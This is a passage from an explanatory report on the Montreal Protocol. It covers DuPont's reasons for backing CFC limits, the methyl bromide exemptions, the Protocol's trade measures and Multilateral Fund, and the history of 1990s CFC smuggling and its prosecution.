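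Producers could also profit from CFCs themselves, since a cap would make them scarce and raise their price. EPA projected that the five American producers would gain about $7 billion, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes* (1988). These profits would end when production did, so they gave producers a reason to support a cap and oppose a ban. They may help explain why DuPont was willing to accept the Protocol, but not why it went further six months later.

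The most likely explanation combines all three motives. The threat of American rules led DuPont to support a global limit in 1986, and the Ozone Trends Panel convinced it in 1988 that a full phase-out was coming. The prospect of selling substitutes made both decisions easier. This prospect mattered more over time, because DuPont spent over $30 million on substitutes in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989, and needed customers for them. Both the pressure from regulators and the company's interest in a new market are well documented, but how much weight its managers gave to each is a matter of inference.

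### The expired patents

A popular explanation is that DuPont turned against CFCs for profit, because its patents on them had expired. Mostafa Tolba, then head of the United Nations Environment Programme, was quoted in 1990 as saying that industry backed the Protocol because it phased out chemicals "no longer protected by patents" and let companies sell more profitable ones. Some people who rejected ozone science went further and claimed that the producers had invented the problem of ozone depletion.

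The dates do not fit the claim that DuPont supported a ban because its CFC patents were expiring. Production of CFC-12 began in December 1930, and General Motors received an American patent on its use as a refrigerant in 1935, according to Salem Press. American patents then lasted 17 years, so this one expired in 1952. Companies may have held later patents on better manufacturing processes, but the basic patent had expired more than 30 years before DuPont changed its position, and the company spent 12 of those years defending CFCs against the ozone theory. DuPont officials, who had an obvious interest in saying so, told Maxwell and Briscoe that patent expiry had no influence.

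Expired patents help explain why CFCs had become a low-margin commodity, since any competent chemical company could make them. But new patents are more likely to have influenced DuPont, whose researchers had filed 20 on HFC refrigerants by the end of 1989, according to the company's account in *DuPont Scientist Works to Develop Safer Refrigerants*.

### How a ban can favour a producer

Economists call the general mechanism "raising rivals' costs". If a rule forces everyone to switch to a product that is harder to make, the firms best able to make it gain an advantage over the others. They may even end up better off than they would expect to be without the rule.

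Some invented figures show how. Suppose the world buys a million tonnes of CFCs a year and producers earn $1 on each kilogram. A large firm sells 150,000 tonnes at home, half of its home market, and 100,000 tonnes abroad. After a ban, 40 per cent of customers buy a chemical substitute and the rest find another method. The substitute earns $2.50 a kilogram, but developing and making it adds $150 million a year in fixed costs. The large firm captures 35 per cent of the substitute market if that market is worldwide, or half if it is confined to the firm's own country.

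| Outcome | Large firm's yearly profit |
|---|---|
| No ban | 250,000 tonnes × $1/kg = $250 million |
| Global ban | 140,000 tonnes × $2.50/kg − $150 million = $200 million |
| Ban at home only | $100 million from CFCs abroad + 60,000 tonnes × $2.50/kg − $150 million = $100 million |

This firm would prefer no ban, but if it expects its own government to act anyway, it will lobby for a global ban. A global ban gives it a bigger market for the substitute and costs it $50 million a year instead of $150 million. A small firm with 5 per cent of the CFC market earns $50 million without a ban and cannot afford the $150 million, so it would lose all its earnings under either a national or a global ban.

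If the margin on the substitute rises above about $2.86 a kilogram, the large firm earns more under a global ban than under no ban. Much of the disagreement between Parson and those who stress profit is about whether DuPont expected a margin above that level. DuPont's resistance to deep cuts in 1987 suggests that it either expected a lower margin or was too unsure of its substitutes to take the risk.

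DuPont was right to be unsure whether it would profit from a ban. Electronics companies stopped using CFC-113, the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business, without waiting for DuPont to offer a replacement. Congress taxed away part of what producers gained from the scarcity of CFCs. It also limited HCFCs, which DuPont had hoped would meet up to 40 per cent of the former demand for CFCs. Hoechst had planned to sell HFCs to German refrigerator makers, but they chose hydrocarbons instead. Falkner concludes that the producers never found a solution that benefited everyone.

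Producers supported restrictions only as far as their own replacements allowed. In 1990 DuPont warned Congress against limiting HCFCs, arguing that limits would lead users to keep their CFC equipment for longer. ICI had invested less in HCFCs and more in HFCs, and it told the British government that an early move to HFCs was feasible. Governments soon divided along the same lines. The United States and France, home to the leading HCFC producers, defended those chemicals in the 1990s, while most other European governments wanted to end their use sooner.

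### Methyl bromide, where producers had nothing else to sell

Methyl bromide, a gas that growers use to sterilise soil before planting, destroys ozone. In the early 1990s the United States used about 25,000 tonnes a year, almost 40 per cent of the world total, and roughly half of that went to strawberries in California and tomatoes in Florida. By the mid-1990s the Protocol's scientists calculated that ending its use by 2001 would do more for the ozone layer than any other remaining measure. In 1997 the parties agreed that developed countries would stop by 2005, but they allowed "critical use" exemptions.

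Methyl bromide's manufacturers had no plans to sell a replacement. When they joined the treaty's expert committee on the chemical, they and many users fought to have it conclude that no alternatives existed. In 1989, the organisers of the expert panels had kept CFC producers out because they expected similar obstruction, but the producers did not obstruct the panels once they were admitted. One company, Atochem, made both CFCs and methyl bromide. It began competing to sell HCFCs and HFCs after 1987, but had no substitute for methyl bromide to sell to strawberry growers.

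A global CFC ban raised costs for all refrigerator makers, but American strawberry growers feared that a methyl bromide ban would raise their costs and leave those of their Chinese rivals, who used very little of it, unchanged. DuPont hoped for the reverse from a global rule. By 2003, Chinese farmers had overtaken the Americans in the Japanese market for frozen strawberries. Gareau thinks labour and land costs mattered more to the American growers' competitive position, and studies that supported the phase-out estimated much smaller losses than the growers did.

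The test for an exemption also favoured the growers, because a government only had to find that doing without methyl bromide would cause "a significant market disruption". The essential-use test for CFCs was much stricter. When other parties opposed the American request for exemptions in 2003, the American delegation warned that a refusal could break up the domestic coalition that supported the treaty. The United States obtained exemptions for nearly 10,000 tonnes for strawberries and tomatoes in 2005. Its critical uses still came to more than 5,000 tonnes in 2007, compared with 700 for the European Union, so American resistance delayed the phase-out, although use continued to fall.

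The two cases differed in more than the lack of a product to sell. The public cared less about methyl bromide than about spray cans, and scientists lowered their estimate of its ozone-depleting potential from 0.7 to 0.4 during the negotiations. The comparison therefore cannot show how much of the delay the producers caused.

The phaseout of halons, which are used to fight fires, is evidence that a ban can succeed before producers have a full replacement to sell. Developed countries ended halon production in 1994, two years before they ended CFC production, although chemical alternatives were not yet fully on the market. Users already had large stocks, and they used only a small fraction of the halon they bought on actual fires. They could manage without new supplies by recycling what they had and avoiding needless discharges. Strawberry growers could not do the same with methyl bromide, because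 they used it up every time they treated a field.

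## How did trade measures and payments bring countries in?

DuPont would accept a limit on CFCs if its foreign competitors faced the same one, but a treaty binds only the governments that join it. Because the ozone layer protects everyone, a country outside the Protocol would benefit from other countries' cuts while its own factories went on selling CFCs, perhaps to customers that members had given up. Developing countries also had reason to hesitate because they had done little of the damage, and many millions of their people would soon be able to afford refrigerators, which used CFCs. India and China, with nearly 40 per cent of the world's population between them, did not sign in 1987.

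The negotiators wrote a threat to trade into the 1987 text, and the parties added money three years later.

### Article 4

Article 4 of the Protocol governs trade between countries that have joined and those that have not. Its four steps cover the chemicals first, then goods increasingly removed from them. The dates below are for the CFCs and halons in the 1987 agreement. They come from the current text of the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4* and from *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), a study by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

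| Trade with countries outside the treaty | Timetable | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Imports of the chemicals | Ban from January 1990 | Took effect |
| Exports of the chemicals | Ban from January 1993 | Took effect, with a wider scope than in 1987 |
| Imports of products containing them | List of products due by January 1992, ban within a year of the list taking effect | List took effect in May 1992 |
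| Imports of products made with them but not containing them | Decision on feasibility due by January 1994 | Parties dropped the idea in 1993 |

The export ban in the 1987 version of the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4* applied only to developing-country parties. Developed countries could still export to non-parties, but from 1993 they could no longer subtract those exports when calculating their own consumption. A country that made 10,000 tonnes of CFCs and sold 3,000 of them to a non-party would have to count all 10,000 against its limit, so it would have good reason to urge its customers to join. The parties later extended the export ban to all members, starting with the 1990 London Amendment.

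The product list covered vehicle air conditioners, refrigerators and other cooling equipment, non-medical aerosols, portable fire extinguishers, insulation boards and pipe covers, and pre-polymers, which are ingredients for making foam. Customs officers can check these goods because they still contain CFCs.

The fourth step would have covered many more products, because manufacturers in the late 1980s used CFCs to make everything from electronics to flash-frozen food. But when the treaty's technical panel studied the idea in 1993, it found that detecting traces of CFC in such products would be very expensive where it was possible at all. If a factory had used CFC-113 to wash a circuit board, no test could show it. The panel concluded that the cost of detection far outweighed any benefit to the ozone layer. The parties agreed that a restriction was "not feasible" at that stage, as the Ozone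 Secretariat's *Decision V/17* records, and asked the panel to keep the question under review.

Two other provisions kept CFC makers from moving abroad. Parties had to discourage exports of CFC technology to non-parties, and they could not offer new subsidies, aid or credit for equipment that would help non-parties make CFCs. The parties could still allow trade with a non-party that met the treaty's limits and reported its data, so a country could avoid the trade restrictions without formally joining.

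Each time the parties amended the Montreal Protocol to add chemicals, governments had to decide whether to ratify the amendment. A country that has not accepted the limits on a chemical counts as a non-party for trade in that chemical. By September 1997, 163 countries had ratified the Protocol, but only 116 had ratified the London amendment and 72 the Copenhagen amendment of 1992.

### The tipping point

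Scott Barrett is generally pessimistic about large environmental agreements but regards the Montreal Protocol as an exception. In *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (2009), he attributes its success above all to the "carrot" of payments and the "stick" of trade restrictions. The restrictions put more pressure on outsiders as more countries join. When there are few members, an outsider can still trade with most of the world. As membership grows, the outsider has fewer places to buy CFCs and sell its refrigerators, until staying out costs more than joining.

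An illustration with invented figures shows where the balance tips. Suppose there are 101 identical countries, and each earns $2 million a year from trade with each of the others in CFCs and goods that contain them. The treaty stops this trade between members and outsiders. Members can replace it with trade in CFC-free goods among themselves. Joining also costs a country $60 million a year, after subtracting the small benefit it gets from its own contribution to saving the ozone layer. If *n* of the other 100 countries have joined, the yearly losses in millions of dollars are:

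Loss from staying out = 2*n*
Loss from joining = 60 + 2(100 − *n*)

The two are equal when *n* is 65. The last column of the table adds a yearly payment of $40 million to each country that joins.

| Other countries that have joined | Loss from staying out | Loss from joining | Loss from joining with payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $40 million | $220 million | $180 million |
| 60 | $120 million | $140 million | $100 million |
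| 65 | $130 million | $130 million | $90 million |
| 90 | $180 million | $80 million | $40 million |

With 60 members, the country would join only if paid, but with 90 it would join without payment. The payment lowers the tipping point from 65 members to 55, so money matters most early on. Without the trade restriction, joining would cost $60 million however many others had joined, so a fund would have to offer every country at least that much.

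The real trade restrictions were milder than those in the illustration. Article 4 did not stop members from selling refrigerators to outsiders, so they lost less trade by joining, which would lower the tipping point. A country with a huge home market also loses less when foreigners stop buying its refrigerators, so the threat was probably weaker for China than for a small exporter.

The illustration has two stable outcomes. Each government will join if it expects nearly everyone to join, and stay out if it expects few to. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) similarly finds that linking trade to a shared benefit, such as a stable climate, at best turns the problem into a coordination game, in which each country's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do. The agreement still needs some way to bring in enough countries that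 the rest will want to join.

The trade measures on CFCs were effective largely because the Protocol's first members were such large consumers. The Protocol could enter into force only after at least 11 countries with two-thirds of the world's estimated consumption had ratified it. In 1986 the United States, the European Community and Japan together consumed 842,000 ozone-weighted tonnes of CFCs and halons, about 18 times as much as China. Once these economies had joined, a country outside the Protocol had lost its best customers, even if most governments had yet to join.

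A threat to block imports also has to be believable, which is difficult because blocking them usually harms some of a country's own businesses and consumers. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warns that strong trade restrictions might lack credibility and legitimacy if used to enforce a climate treaty. The CFC restrictions were more credible because they covered a narrow range of goods and members were giving up CFCs anyway. An American refrigerator maker that had paid to convert its factory would be glad if its government blocked cheap refrigerators from a country that still used CFC-12.

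### The Multilateral Fund

The threat of trade measures was not enough to persuade India or China to join. According to the OECD, both made clear they would join only if they received enough money. The parties agreed to create the Multilateral Fund at their London meeting in 1990. Developed countries contribute according to the scale that sets their shares of the United Nations budget. Developed and developing countries each hold half the seats on the Fund's executive committee, so neither group can outvote the other.

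The Fund pays the "agreed incremental costs" of complying with the Protocol, meaning what a country spends beyond what it would have spent without the treaty. If a refrigerator factory needed $3 million of new equipment to use isobutane safely, but would save $500,000 on refrigerant, its incremental cost would be $2.5 million. The Fund would not pay for an expansion the factory had already planned. The Fund also pays for training, technical advice and the government offices that collect data and write national plans.

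Donors budgeted $160 million for the first three years, 1991 to 1993, plus $80 million to cover the entry of India and China. They agreed on $510 million for the next three years and $540 million for the three after that. By the early 2020s, the executive committee had approved roughly $4 billion of spending.

The Fund's projects look like good value. In 1997 the World Bank, one of the four agencies that carry them out, had a $250 million portfolio meant to eliminate more than 50,000 tonnes of yearly CFC use, or about $5 per kilogram. The equivalent figures were about $7 for the United Nations Industrial Development Organization and $8 for the United Nations Development Programme. The Fund pays for a factory's conversion once, but the factory avoids the CFCs every year. However, these figures were forecasts for approved projects, and spending was slow. By the middle of 1997 the Development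 Programme had spent only $62 million of its $158 million.

The grace period let developing countries increase their CFC use after they joined. Between 1986 and 1994, China's consumption of CFCs and halons rose from 46,600 weighted tonnes to 90,900, and India's almost tripled, to 7,000. The Fund could help foam and refrigerator factories switch away from CFCs, but new factories could still open and buy the CFCs that those factories no longer needed.

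The Fund therefore began to pay producers to close. In March 1999 its executive committee agreed to give China $150 million over about ten years to shut down its CFC production. China had to keep output under a ceiling that fell from year to year, and independent auditors checked the plants' records before the Fund paid the next instalment. India accepted a similar agreement for $82 million later that year, and Argentina, Mexico and Venezuela followed. China ended CFC production for ordinary uses in July 2007, two and a half years before its deadline.

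Buying out the producers limited the total supply of CFCs, which factory conversions alone could not do. But if the plants closed before their customers had changed equipment, the price of CFCs would rise and anyone with a hidden supply would profit. So the Fund had to keep paying for conversions while production fell. The auditors could verify only the plants covered by the agreement.

*Who will win the ozone game*, a game-theoretic analysis of the Protocol, argues that developing countries had a fairly strong bargaining position and could have obtained more if they had exploited it. Rich countries' cuts would have done little to protect the ozone layer if India and China had started using CFCs on a Western scale. But to use this leverage fully, the two governments would have had to convince everyone that they were ready to stay out of the Protocol and accept the trade restrictions.

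The parties still bargain over the Fund, though most of its money now goes towards replacing HCFCs and HFCs, and CFCs are a small part of its work. In November 2026 they agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, of which $360 million is new money and the rest is left over from earlier years, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The treaty's technical panel had estimated that $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion was needed, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), but the Secretariat calls the package adequate. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that the Fund has approved $174.5 million for first-stage HFC plans in 91 countries and is helping 127 countries inventory their banks of used or unwanted gases.

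### When a member misses its limits

A country could also join, collect the money and fail to make the cuts. The parties adopted a trial procedure for such cases in 1990 and a permanent one in 1992. A case starts when a government reports its own difficulties, another government complains, or the Secretariat spots a problem in the yearly figures. A committee of ten parties then asks the government in question for an explanation and tries to agree on a plan with it, which usually sets a ceiling for each year until the country is back within its limits. The full meeting of the parties makes the final decision.

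The parties can respond with help, a formal caution or the suspension of the country's rights and privileges under the treaty. Help may include money, technology or advice on collecting data. A suspended country can lose its access to the Fund and its right to trade in controlled chemicals with other members. Typically, the parties approve a country's plan and caution that if it falls behind, they may use measures under Article 4, such as ensuring that other members stop supplying it with CFCs. Members would then treat the country much like one outside the treaty.

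Help usually comes before punishment for practical reasons. Many governments lacked the staff to count their CFCs, let alone control them. By August 1997, only 113 of 161 parties had reported their data for 1995. The system also relies on self-reporting, and a government has reason to admit its failures if it expects help but to hide them if it expects punishment.

The threat of a trade ban is real, but the parties have been reluctant to extend it. In 1997 they made import and export licensing compulsory but rejected a proposal to ban trade with members that failed to introduce it. They did agree that a country still making a chemical after its phase-out deadline must not export used or recycled supplies of it. The rule was aimed at cases such as Russia's.

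### Threats or money?

South Korea, which joined the treaty in 1992, is the best evidence that the trade measures brought countries in. Its own factories supplied 36 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances it used in 1989 and 52 per cent in 1990. It could probably have become self-sufficient, so a ban on selling CFCs to countries outside the treaty would not have troubled it for long. It also expected conversion to cost far more than the Fund was likely to provide. But South Korea exported $13.5 billion worth of electronics in 1989, and its main markets, the United States and Europe, were inside the treaty.

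The fourth step threatened those exports most directly, since CFC-113 washes off a circuit board and does not remain in the product. The parties abandoned that step in 1993, a year after South Korea joined. No customs service could have enforced it, because there was nothing to detect, but nobody could be sure of that at the time, so South Korea's exporters had reason to fear it.

The best evidence that payments brought countries in comes from India and China, which both made money a condition of joining. Their statements are not conclusive, because a government that had already decided to join would still have had good reason to demand payment first. But the donors took the condition seriously enough to set aside $80 million to meet it. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

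The OECD reports that, apart from Mexico, very few developing countries joined before the London meeting of 1990, and that membership then grew rapidly. This timing is consistent with the Fund having drawn them in, but the same meeting also extended the export ban to developed countries, and the restriction on products was then two or three years away. Chemical companies had also made clear by 1990 that they would leave the CFC business. A government that joined in 1991 may have been responding to the Fund or any of these other changes.

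Economists have tried to measure the influence of trade more precisely. Wagner (2016), in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, modelled ratification as a game in which each government decides in every period whether to join or wait. He estimated from the actual ratification dates that one country's entry made others more eager to follow. A survey by Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa, *The Participation Dilemma*, reports that this effect shortened the time to ratification by an average of 12 per cent, or 208 days, which implies that a typical country would otherwise have taken about four and three-quarter years. Trade relationships accounted for a reduction of 11 per cent and seem to have mattered more than the other channels Wagner considered, such as reputation and fairness.

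A difference of a few months is much smaller than one might expect from Barrett's argument. But Wagner estimated how much sooner countries joined, not how many would have stayed out for good without Article 4. Close trading partners also influence each other in ways unrelated to a ban on CFCs. A study by Eric Neumayer, described by Bellelli and colleagues, helps a little with this second problem. He examined six environmental treaties and found that a country's imports and exports were related to ratification only for the three that restrict trade, including the Montreal Protocol. If trade simply made governments more cooperative, the same relationship should have appeared for the other three. Six treaties are a small sample, though.

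The statistical evidence for payments is broader but less specific to CFCs. Bellelli and colleagues cite research on 220 treaties that found countries were more likely to ratify those offering developing countries financial or technical help. The treaties differ in many other ways, so the finding supports the general idea of a fund but doesn't establish what the Montreal Protocol's fund achieved.

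Some researchers have questioned how much persuasion rich countries needed. In 1997 James Murdoch and Todd Sandler found that richer countries had reduced their CFC emissions more before the treaty took hold, and argued that the first targets required little more than countries would have done voluntarily. Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, objected that many of the emission figures were estimates, which overstated the reductions compared with the figures countries had reported to the United Nations. Even if Murdoch and Sandler were right about the first targets, their argument would not extend to the full phase-out or to countries whose CFC use was still growing.

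Barrett writes that the sanctions were "so credible, in fact, that they never had to be used". The import ban became law in 1990, but so many countries joined that there were soon almost none left to exclude. The lack of punished outsiders is weak evidence for either explanation, because it would be expected whether governments joined because they believed the threat or joined for the money and the threat made no difference.

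The OECD considers it impossible to determine how much each factor contributed, but it suggests a sequence that fits the illustration above, in which payments brought in India and China, and their entry left the remaining outsiders with so few trading partners that joining was in nearly every country's interest. According to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*, ratification became universal in 2009. Separating the two influences would require one group of developing countries that faced the full trade restrictions with no prospect of payment, and another that was offered payment with no threat to its trade. Neither group existed, because before 1990 there was no Fund and most of the restrictions had not yet begun, and afterwards both applied to every developing country that considered joining.

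## How were CFCs smuggled in the 1990s, and what ended it?

Article 4 cut off CFC supplies to countries outside the treaty, but the smugglers of the 1990s worked mainly between countries inside it. Members had different timetables for phasing out CFCs, so a factory in India or China could legally make CFC-12 that an American could import only by getting a permit and paying a heavy tax. Elliott, in *Smuggling Networks and the Black Market in Ozone Depleting Substances*, calls the black market a direct consequence of the agreed cuts. Governments had not expected a black market and had included nothing about illegal trade in the Protocol.

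### Why smuggling paid

By the mid-1990s, new American cars came with HFC-134a in their air conditioners, but about 80 million cars built before 1994 still used CFC-12, the Associated Press reported in January 1997. The older air conditioners had to be refilled every two or three years. A refill that had once cost about $20 could now cost $200, and converting the car to a new refrigerant could cost $1,000, according to Sheff, in *The Chilling Effect*. At $200 every two and a half years, refills cost $80 a year, so the conversion would have taken more than 12 years to pay for itself even if the new refrigerant had been free. Most of these cars would not last that long, so their owners lacked the cheap substitute that new-car buyers had.

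The American tax on CFCs had reached $5.35 a pound by 1995 and rose by 45 cents each year after that, under the U.S. Code's *Imposition of tax* (2020). Each increase made avoiding the tax more profitable. In September 1995 the Washington campaign group Ozone Action reported that a 30-pound cylinder of refrigerant cost $70 in Europe and $242 in the United States, according to the Roanoke Times' *CFCs Exported Legally, but Smuggled In* (1995). The tax on 30 pounds of CFC-12 was $160.50.

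| One 30-pound cylinder, 1995 | Honest importer | Smuggler |
|---|---|---|
| Sale price in the United States | $242.00 | $242.00 |
| Purchase price in Europe | $70.00 | $70.00 |
| Excise tax | $160.50 | $0 |
| Left for freight, other costs and profit | $11.50 | $172.00 |

Unpaid tax made up more than nine-tenths of the smuggler's margin until January 1996, when the United States stopped allowing imports of new CFC-12 for ordinary uses. A year later, the Associated Press reported that CFC-12 sold for less than $2 a pound in India or Mexico and $13 to $20 on the American black market. A 30-pound cylinder bought for $60 could sell for $390 to $600. Tax at the 1997 rate would have been $187.50, between a third and somewhat over half of the margin, and scarcity accounted for the rest.

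Smugglers had plenty of CFCs to buy. China raised its production from 4,500 tonnes in 1986 to 44,000 in 1996, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Crime and Crime Again* (2023), and was allowed to do so as a developing-country party. Russia had accepted the 1996 deadline for developed countries but said in advance that it would miss it because it lacked the money. At least seven Russian factories with a combined capacity of 52,700 tonnes a year were still running in 1996, and about half of that capacity was for export, according to Down To Earth's *It comes and it goes*.

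Brokers stood between these factories and the final buyers. Indian manufacturers told Down To Earth that they sold only to licensed dealers or industries and had no duty to track the gas after the sale. Western producers were not always more careful. *Unfinished Business* (Clark and Newman, 2001) found that about 80 per cent of the output of one of Europe's largest remaining CFC plants, in the Netherlands, went to local brokers, supposedly for developing countries.

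### How smugglers used the exemptions

The largest consignments arrived openly at ordinary ports. Smugglers relied on paperwork that placed the gas in a category that the treaty or national law did not restrict.

One such category was goods in transit. The treaty subtracts exports, so a shipment that arrives and leaves again adds nothing to a country's consumption. American law let traders land CFCs untaxed if they were on their way to another country. Smugglers landed the gas, filed papers to show that it had left, and sold it in the United States. Between December 1993 and March 1995, the manager of a Florida shipping line filed 34 false manifests declaring that about 4,000 tons of Russian CFC-12 was going to Curaçao, or about 55 pounds for each of the Caribbean island's 145,000 people. A judge sentenced her to four years and nine months in prison. EPA's *Two Texas Men Admit to CFC Smuggling*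 (1998) describes a smaller version of the scheme. The men admitted helping to bring in 1,200 Russian cylinders on the understanding that these would go on to Mexico, but the gas went by truck to Long Island, New York.

Other smugglers declared new CFCs as recycled. The parties had decided in 1992 not to count used CFCs toward consumption, and in January 1994 the United States stopped limiting imports of them. In 1995 the European Commission licensed a company in Britain to import 2,000 tonnes of recycled CFCs from Russia. The Environmental Investigation Agency considers that amount implausible, because Russia was still making new CFCs and offered no incentive to recover old ones. Two years later the agency set up a front company and asked Chinese exporters for quotes. One offered CFCs at $2 a kilogram with fake recycling certificates. Another said some customers asked it to lower the purity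 of new CFC-12 so that it would pass for recycled.

A broker in Singapore described another method to the agency's investigators in 2003. Smugglers took new CFCs into South Africa, put them in the cooling equipment of mines, removed them soon afterwards and sold them to the United States as recycled. Because the gas had actually been inside a machine, no laboratory test could have exposed the fraud. American officials responded by refusing licences for recycled CFCs from South Africa.

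Smugglers also labeled CFC-12 as HCFC-22, a common refrigerant that came in similar cylinders and could still be imported freely. An exporter in the Chinese port of Ningbo told the investigators that many customers asked for these false labels. This was riskier than calling the gas recycled, because a simple test could distinguish the two chemicals. Smugglers therefore put a row of genuine HCFC-22 cylinders just inside the container doors, where a customs officer would take a sample. The United Nations Environment Programme later supplied customs services with handheld instruments that identify a refrigerant on the spot.

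Some smugglers didn't rely on an exemption. Along the Mexican border, they hid cylinders in cars, carried them across the Rio Grande at night or packed them in boxes marked "tomatoes". One man in Matamoros told Sheff that he had made $30,000 from six trips by boat and truck.

### Operation Cool Breeze

The American response began in Miami, where by 1995 CFCs were reputedly second only to cocaine in value among smuggled goods. Customs agents, EPA, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and Justice Department lawyers worked in a task force called Operation Cool Breeze. The IRS was useful because smugglers who had evaded the import limits had nearly always evaded the excise tax too, so prosecutors could charge them with both.

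In January 1995, a Miami grand jury indicted two people for smuggling 100 tons of CFC-12. The Department of Justice described the case as the first known of its kind under the Clean Air Act in its press release *Miami Grand Jury Indicts Smugglers of Ozone-Depleting CFCs*, which misprints the year as 1994.

A much larger case followed against Refrigeration USA, a distributor in Miami and nearby Hallandale. Importers of CFC-12 needed "consumption allowances", permits that the government issued in shrinking numbers. According to the Department of Justice's *Miami Federal Grand Jury Indicts Four in Multi-Million Dollar "Freon" Excise Tax* (1996), the company imported more than its allowances covered and sent EPA false shipping papers showing that the gas had been re-exported. The 164-count indictment alleged that the defendants had imported more than 4,000 tons and failed to pay more than $22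 million in tax.

The company pleaded guilty to 129 felonies, and in August 1997 a court fined it $37,372,826, according to EPA's *Corporation Fined $37 Million in CFC Case* (1997). EPA's *Ozone-Depleting Substances on the Black Market* reports that the president of an unnamed Florida distributor, evidently the same company, went to prison for 37 months and forfeited more than $13 million.

These penalties were large even compared with the profits. The company admitted smuggling about 8 million pounds, enough to fill about 267,000 cylinders. At the 1995 margin of $172 a cylinder, it and its partners could have made about $46 million before costs. The fine and forfeiture came to about $50 million. The tax was lower before 1995, so the true margin was probably smaller. Other smugglers received lighter penalties. Allied Refrigeration of California took part in a scheme to smuggle in 18,000 cylinders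 and agreed to pay $1 million, according to EPA's *California Company's Clean Air Act Plea Includes $1 Million Fine* (2000). That is about $56 a cylinder, though other participants may have taken some of the profit.

Agents had little chance of finding CFCs by searching at random. More than ten cargo ships docked in Miami every day, and sniffer dogs can't detect an odorless gas. Investigators instead studied shipping documents, used informants and ran stings in which they posed as sellers of smuggled gas. By January 1999, the Miami task force had seized more than a million pounds of CFCs, won 17 convictions and recovered $5.4 million from overseas accounts, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Newest item on black market*.

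The enforcement effort had meanwhile become national. The Environmental Investigation Agency counts 119 people convicted between 1998 and mid-2003, and $40 million in fines. That sum probably includes the $37 million fine of 1997, in which case the count began earlier than the agency states. Sentences also grew longer. In 2002, one of three men who pleaded guilty in Connecticut agreed to a term of 78 to 97 months, according to the Department of Justice's *Smugglers of Ozone Depleting CFCs Plead Guilty* (2002).

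### Europe's slower start

The European Union ended CFC production for most purposes in January 1995, a year before the United States, but took longer to notice the smuggling. It still allowed people to sell and use CFCs, so a cylinder of them in a shop was not evidence of a crime.

Refrigeration companies had expected CFC prices to rise sharply in 1995 as stocks ran down, but most prices in Britain hardly changed. The exception was R502, a CFC-containing refrigerant that Russian factories did not make, whose price rose quickly. Schoon (1995), in *Customs inquiry into secret trade in CFCs*, took this as a sign that Russian gas was making up for the shrinking stocks. Trade figures provided more direct evidence. The European Commission had allowed 500 tonnes of CFCs into Britain from Russia that year, but British statistics already showed 3,800 tonnes in the first six months. Companies that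 made CFC substitutes noticed the discrepancy and told the government, which had not yet set any penalties for such imports.

The first big European case came in 1997. A German company called Taifun had been buying CFC-12 and halons in China and selling them as recycled material from German military stocks. The scheme came to light when a Belgian buyer noticed Chinese markings on the cylinders and had the contents tested. The chemicals contained no impurities, so they could hardly have come from old equipment. Officials then intercepted another 150 tonnes at Rotterdam.

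Taifun had imported about 650 tonnes of CFCs and 365 tonnes of halons in three years. CFC-12 cost $2 a kilogram in China and sold for $35 in Europe as recycled gas. On 650 tonnes, the difference comes to more than $21 million, although other traders may have taken a share. European smugglers faced lighter penalties than those in Miami. In 2001 a court gave Taifun's director a suspended sentence and a fine equivalent to €230,000.

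### How much was smuggled?

Nobody could measure how much gas was smuggled, and the estimates differ by a factor of two or more. The table gives amounts in tonnes, converted from American tons and pounds where necessary.

| Place and period | Estimate, tonnes a year | Made by | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1994 | 9,000 | Federal officials | Informal consensus |
| United States, 1995 | Up to 20,000 | Ozone Action | Shipping records and talks with distributors |
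| United States, 1996 | 9,000 | Federal officials | No method given |
| Europe, 1995 | 8,000 | Dehon Group | Sales minus legal supply |
| Europe, 1996 | 6,500 | Dehon Group | Sales minus legal supply |
| Europe, mid-1990s | 10,000–20,000 | Industry analysts | No method given |
| World, mid-1990s | 20,000 | Environmental Investigation Agency | No method given |
| World, mid-1990s | Up to 38,000 | Unnamed | No method given |

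Dehon's figures, which Down To Earth published, have the clearest basis. The company sold about a third of Europe's CFCs, so it could estimate the whole market by multiplying its own sales by three. It then subtracted what legal sources could have supplied. For 1995 the sum was:

Smuggled = 14,000 sold − 5,000 from stocks − 1,000 recycled = 8,000 tonnes

The smuggling estimate depends heavily on Dehon's market share. If Dehon had held 40 per cent of the market, the same sales would imply a total market of about 11,700 tonnes, with only 5,700 tonnes smuggled. Hidden stocks would reduce the smuggled amount further.

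Several of the people estimating the amount smuggled had an interest in a high figure. Ozone Action wanted all CFC production to stop, and companies that sold substitutes wanted tougher policing. A British official told Schoon that smuggling was probably happening, but less than those companies claimed. American officials had no obvious reason to exaggerate except to gain support for their investigations, and a federal prosecutor in Miami thought the quantity had already fallen by September 1995. US authorities later estimated that 7,500 to 15,000 tonnes of CFC-12 had entered illegally in 1994–95, which is compatible with either 1990s figure.

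Court records set a lower limit on the amount smuggled. Refrigeration USA alone admitted to about 3,600 tonnes over several years. The Florida shipping manager's 4,000 tons may include some of the same gas, so adding the two figures could count it twice.

*A Brief History of Illegal Trade in ODSs and HFCs*, published on an industry website, gives the figure that is hardest to believe, 38,000 tonnes. Smuggling into the United States and Europe would add up to that only if almost the highest estimate for each were correct. The lowest estimates for the two add up to about 15,500 tonnes, which makes the Environmental Investigation Agency's figure of 20,000 more plausible. Clark and Newman put that at over 12 per cent of world production of ozone-depleting substances at the time, enough to keep CFCs cheap and delay the switch to substitutes, but far too little to undo the Protocol's cuts.

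### What ended the trade

Enforcement had an effect in the United States first. In October 1996 the British researcher Duncan Brack said that CFC-12 had become 12 times as expensive there since the phase-out, but only three to four times as expensive in Europe, which had stopped production a year earlier. If smuggled gas had reached both markets equally easily, the increases should have been more similar. The comparison is imperfect, because the United States also had a rising tax and tens of millions of cars that needed refills.

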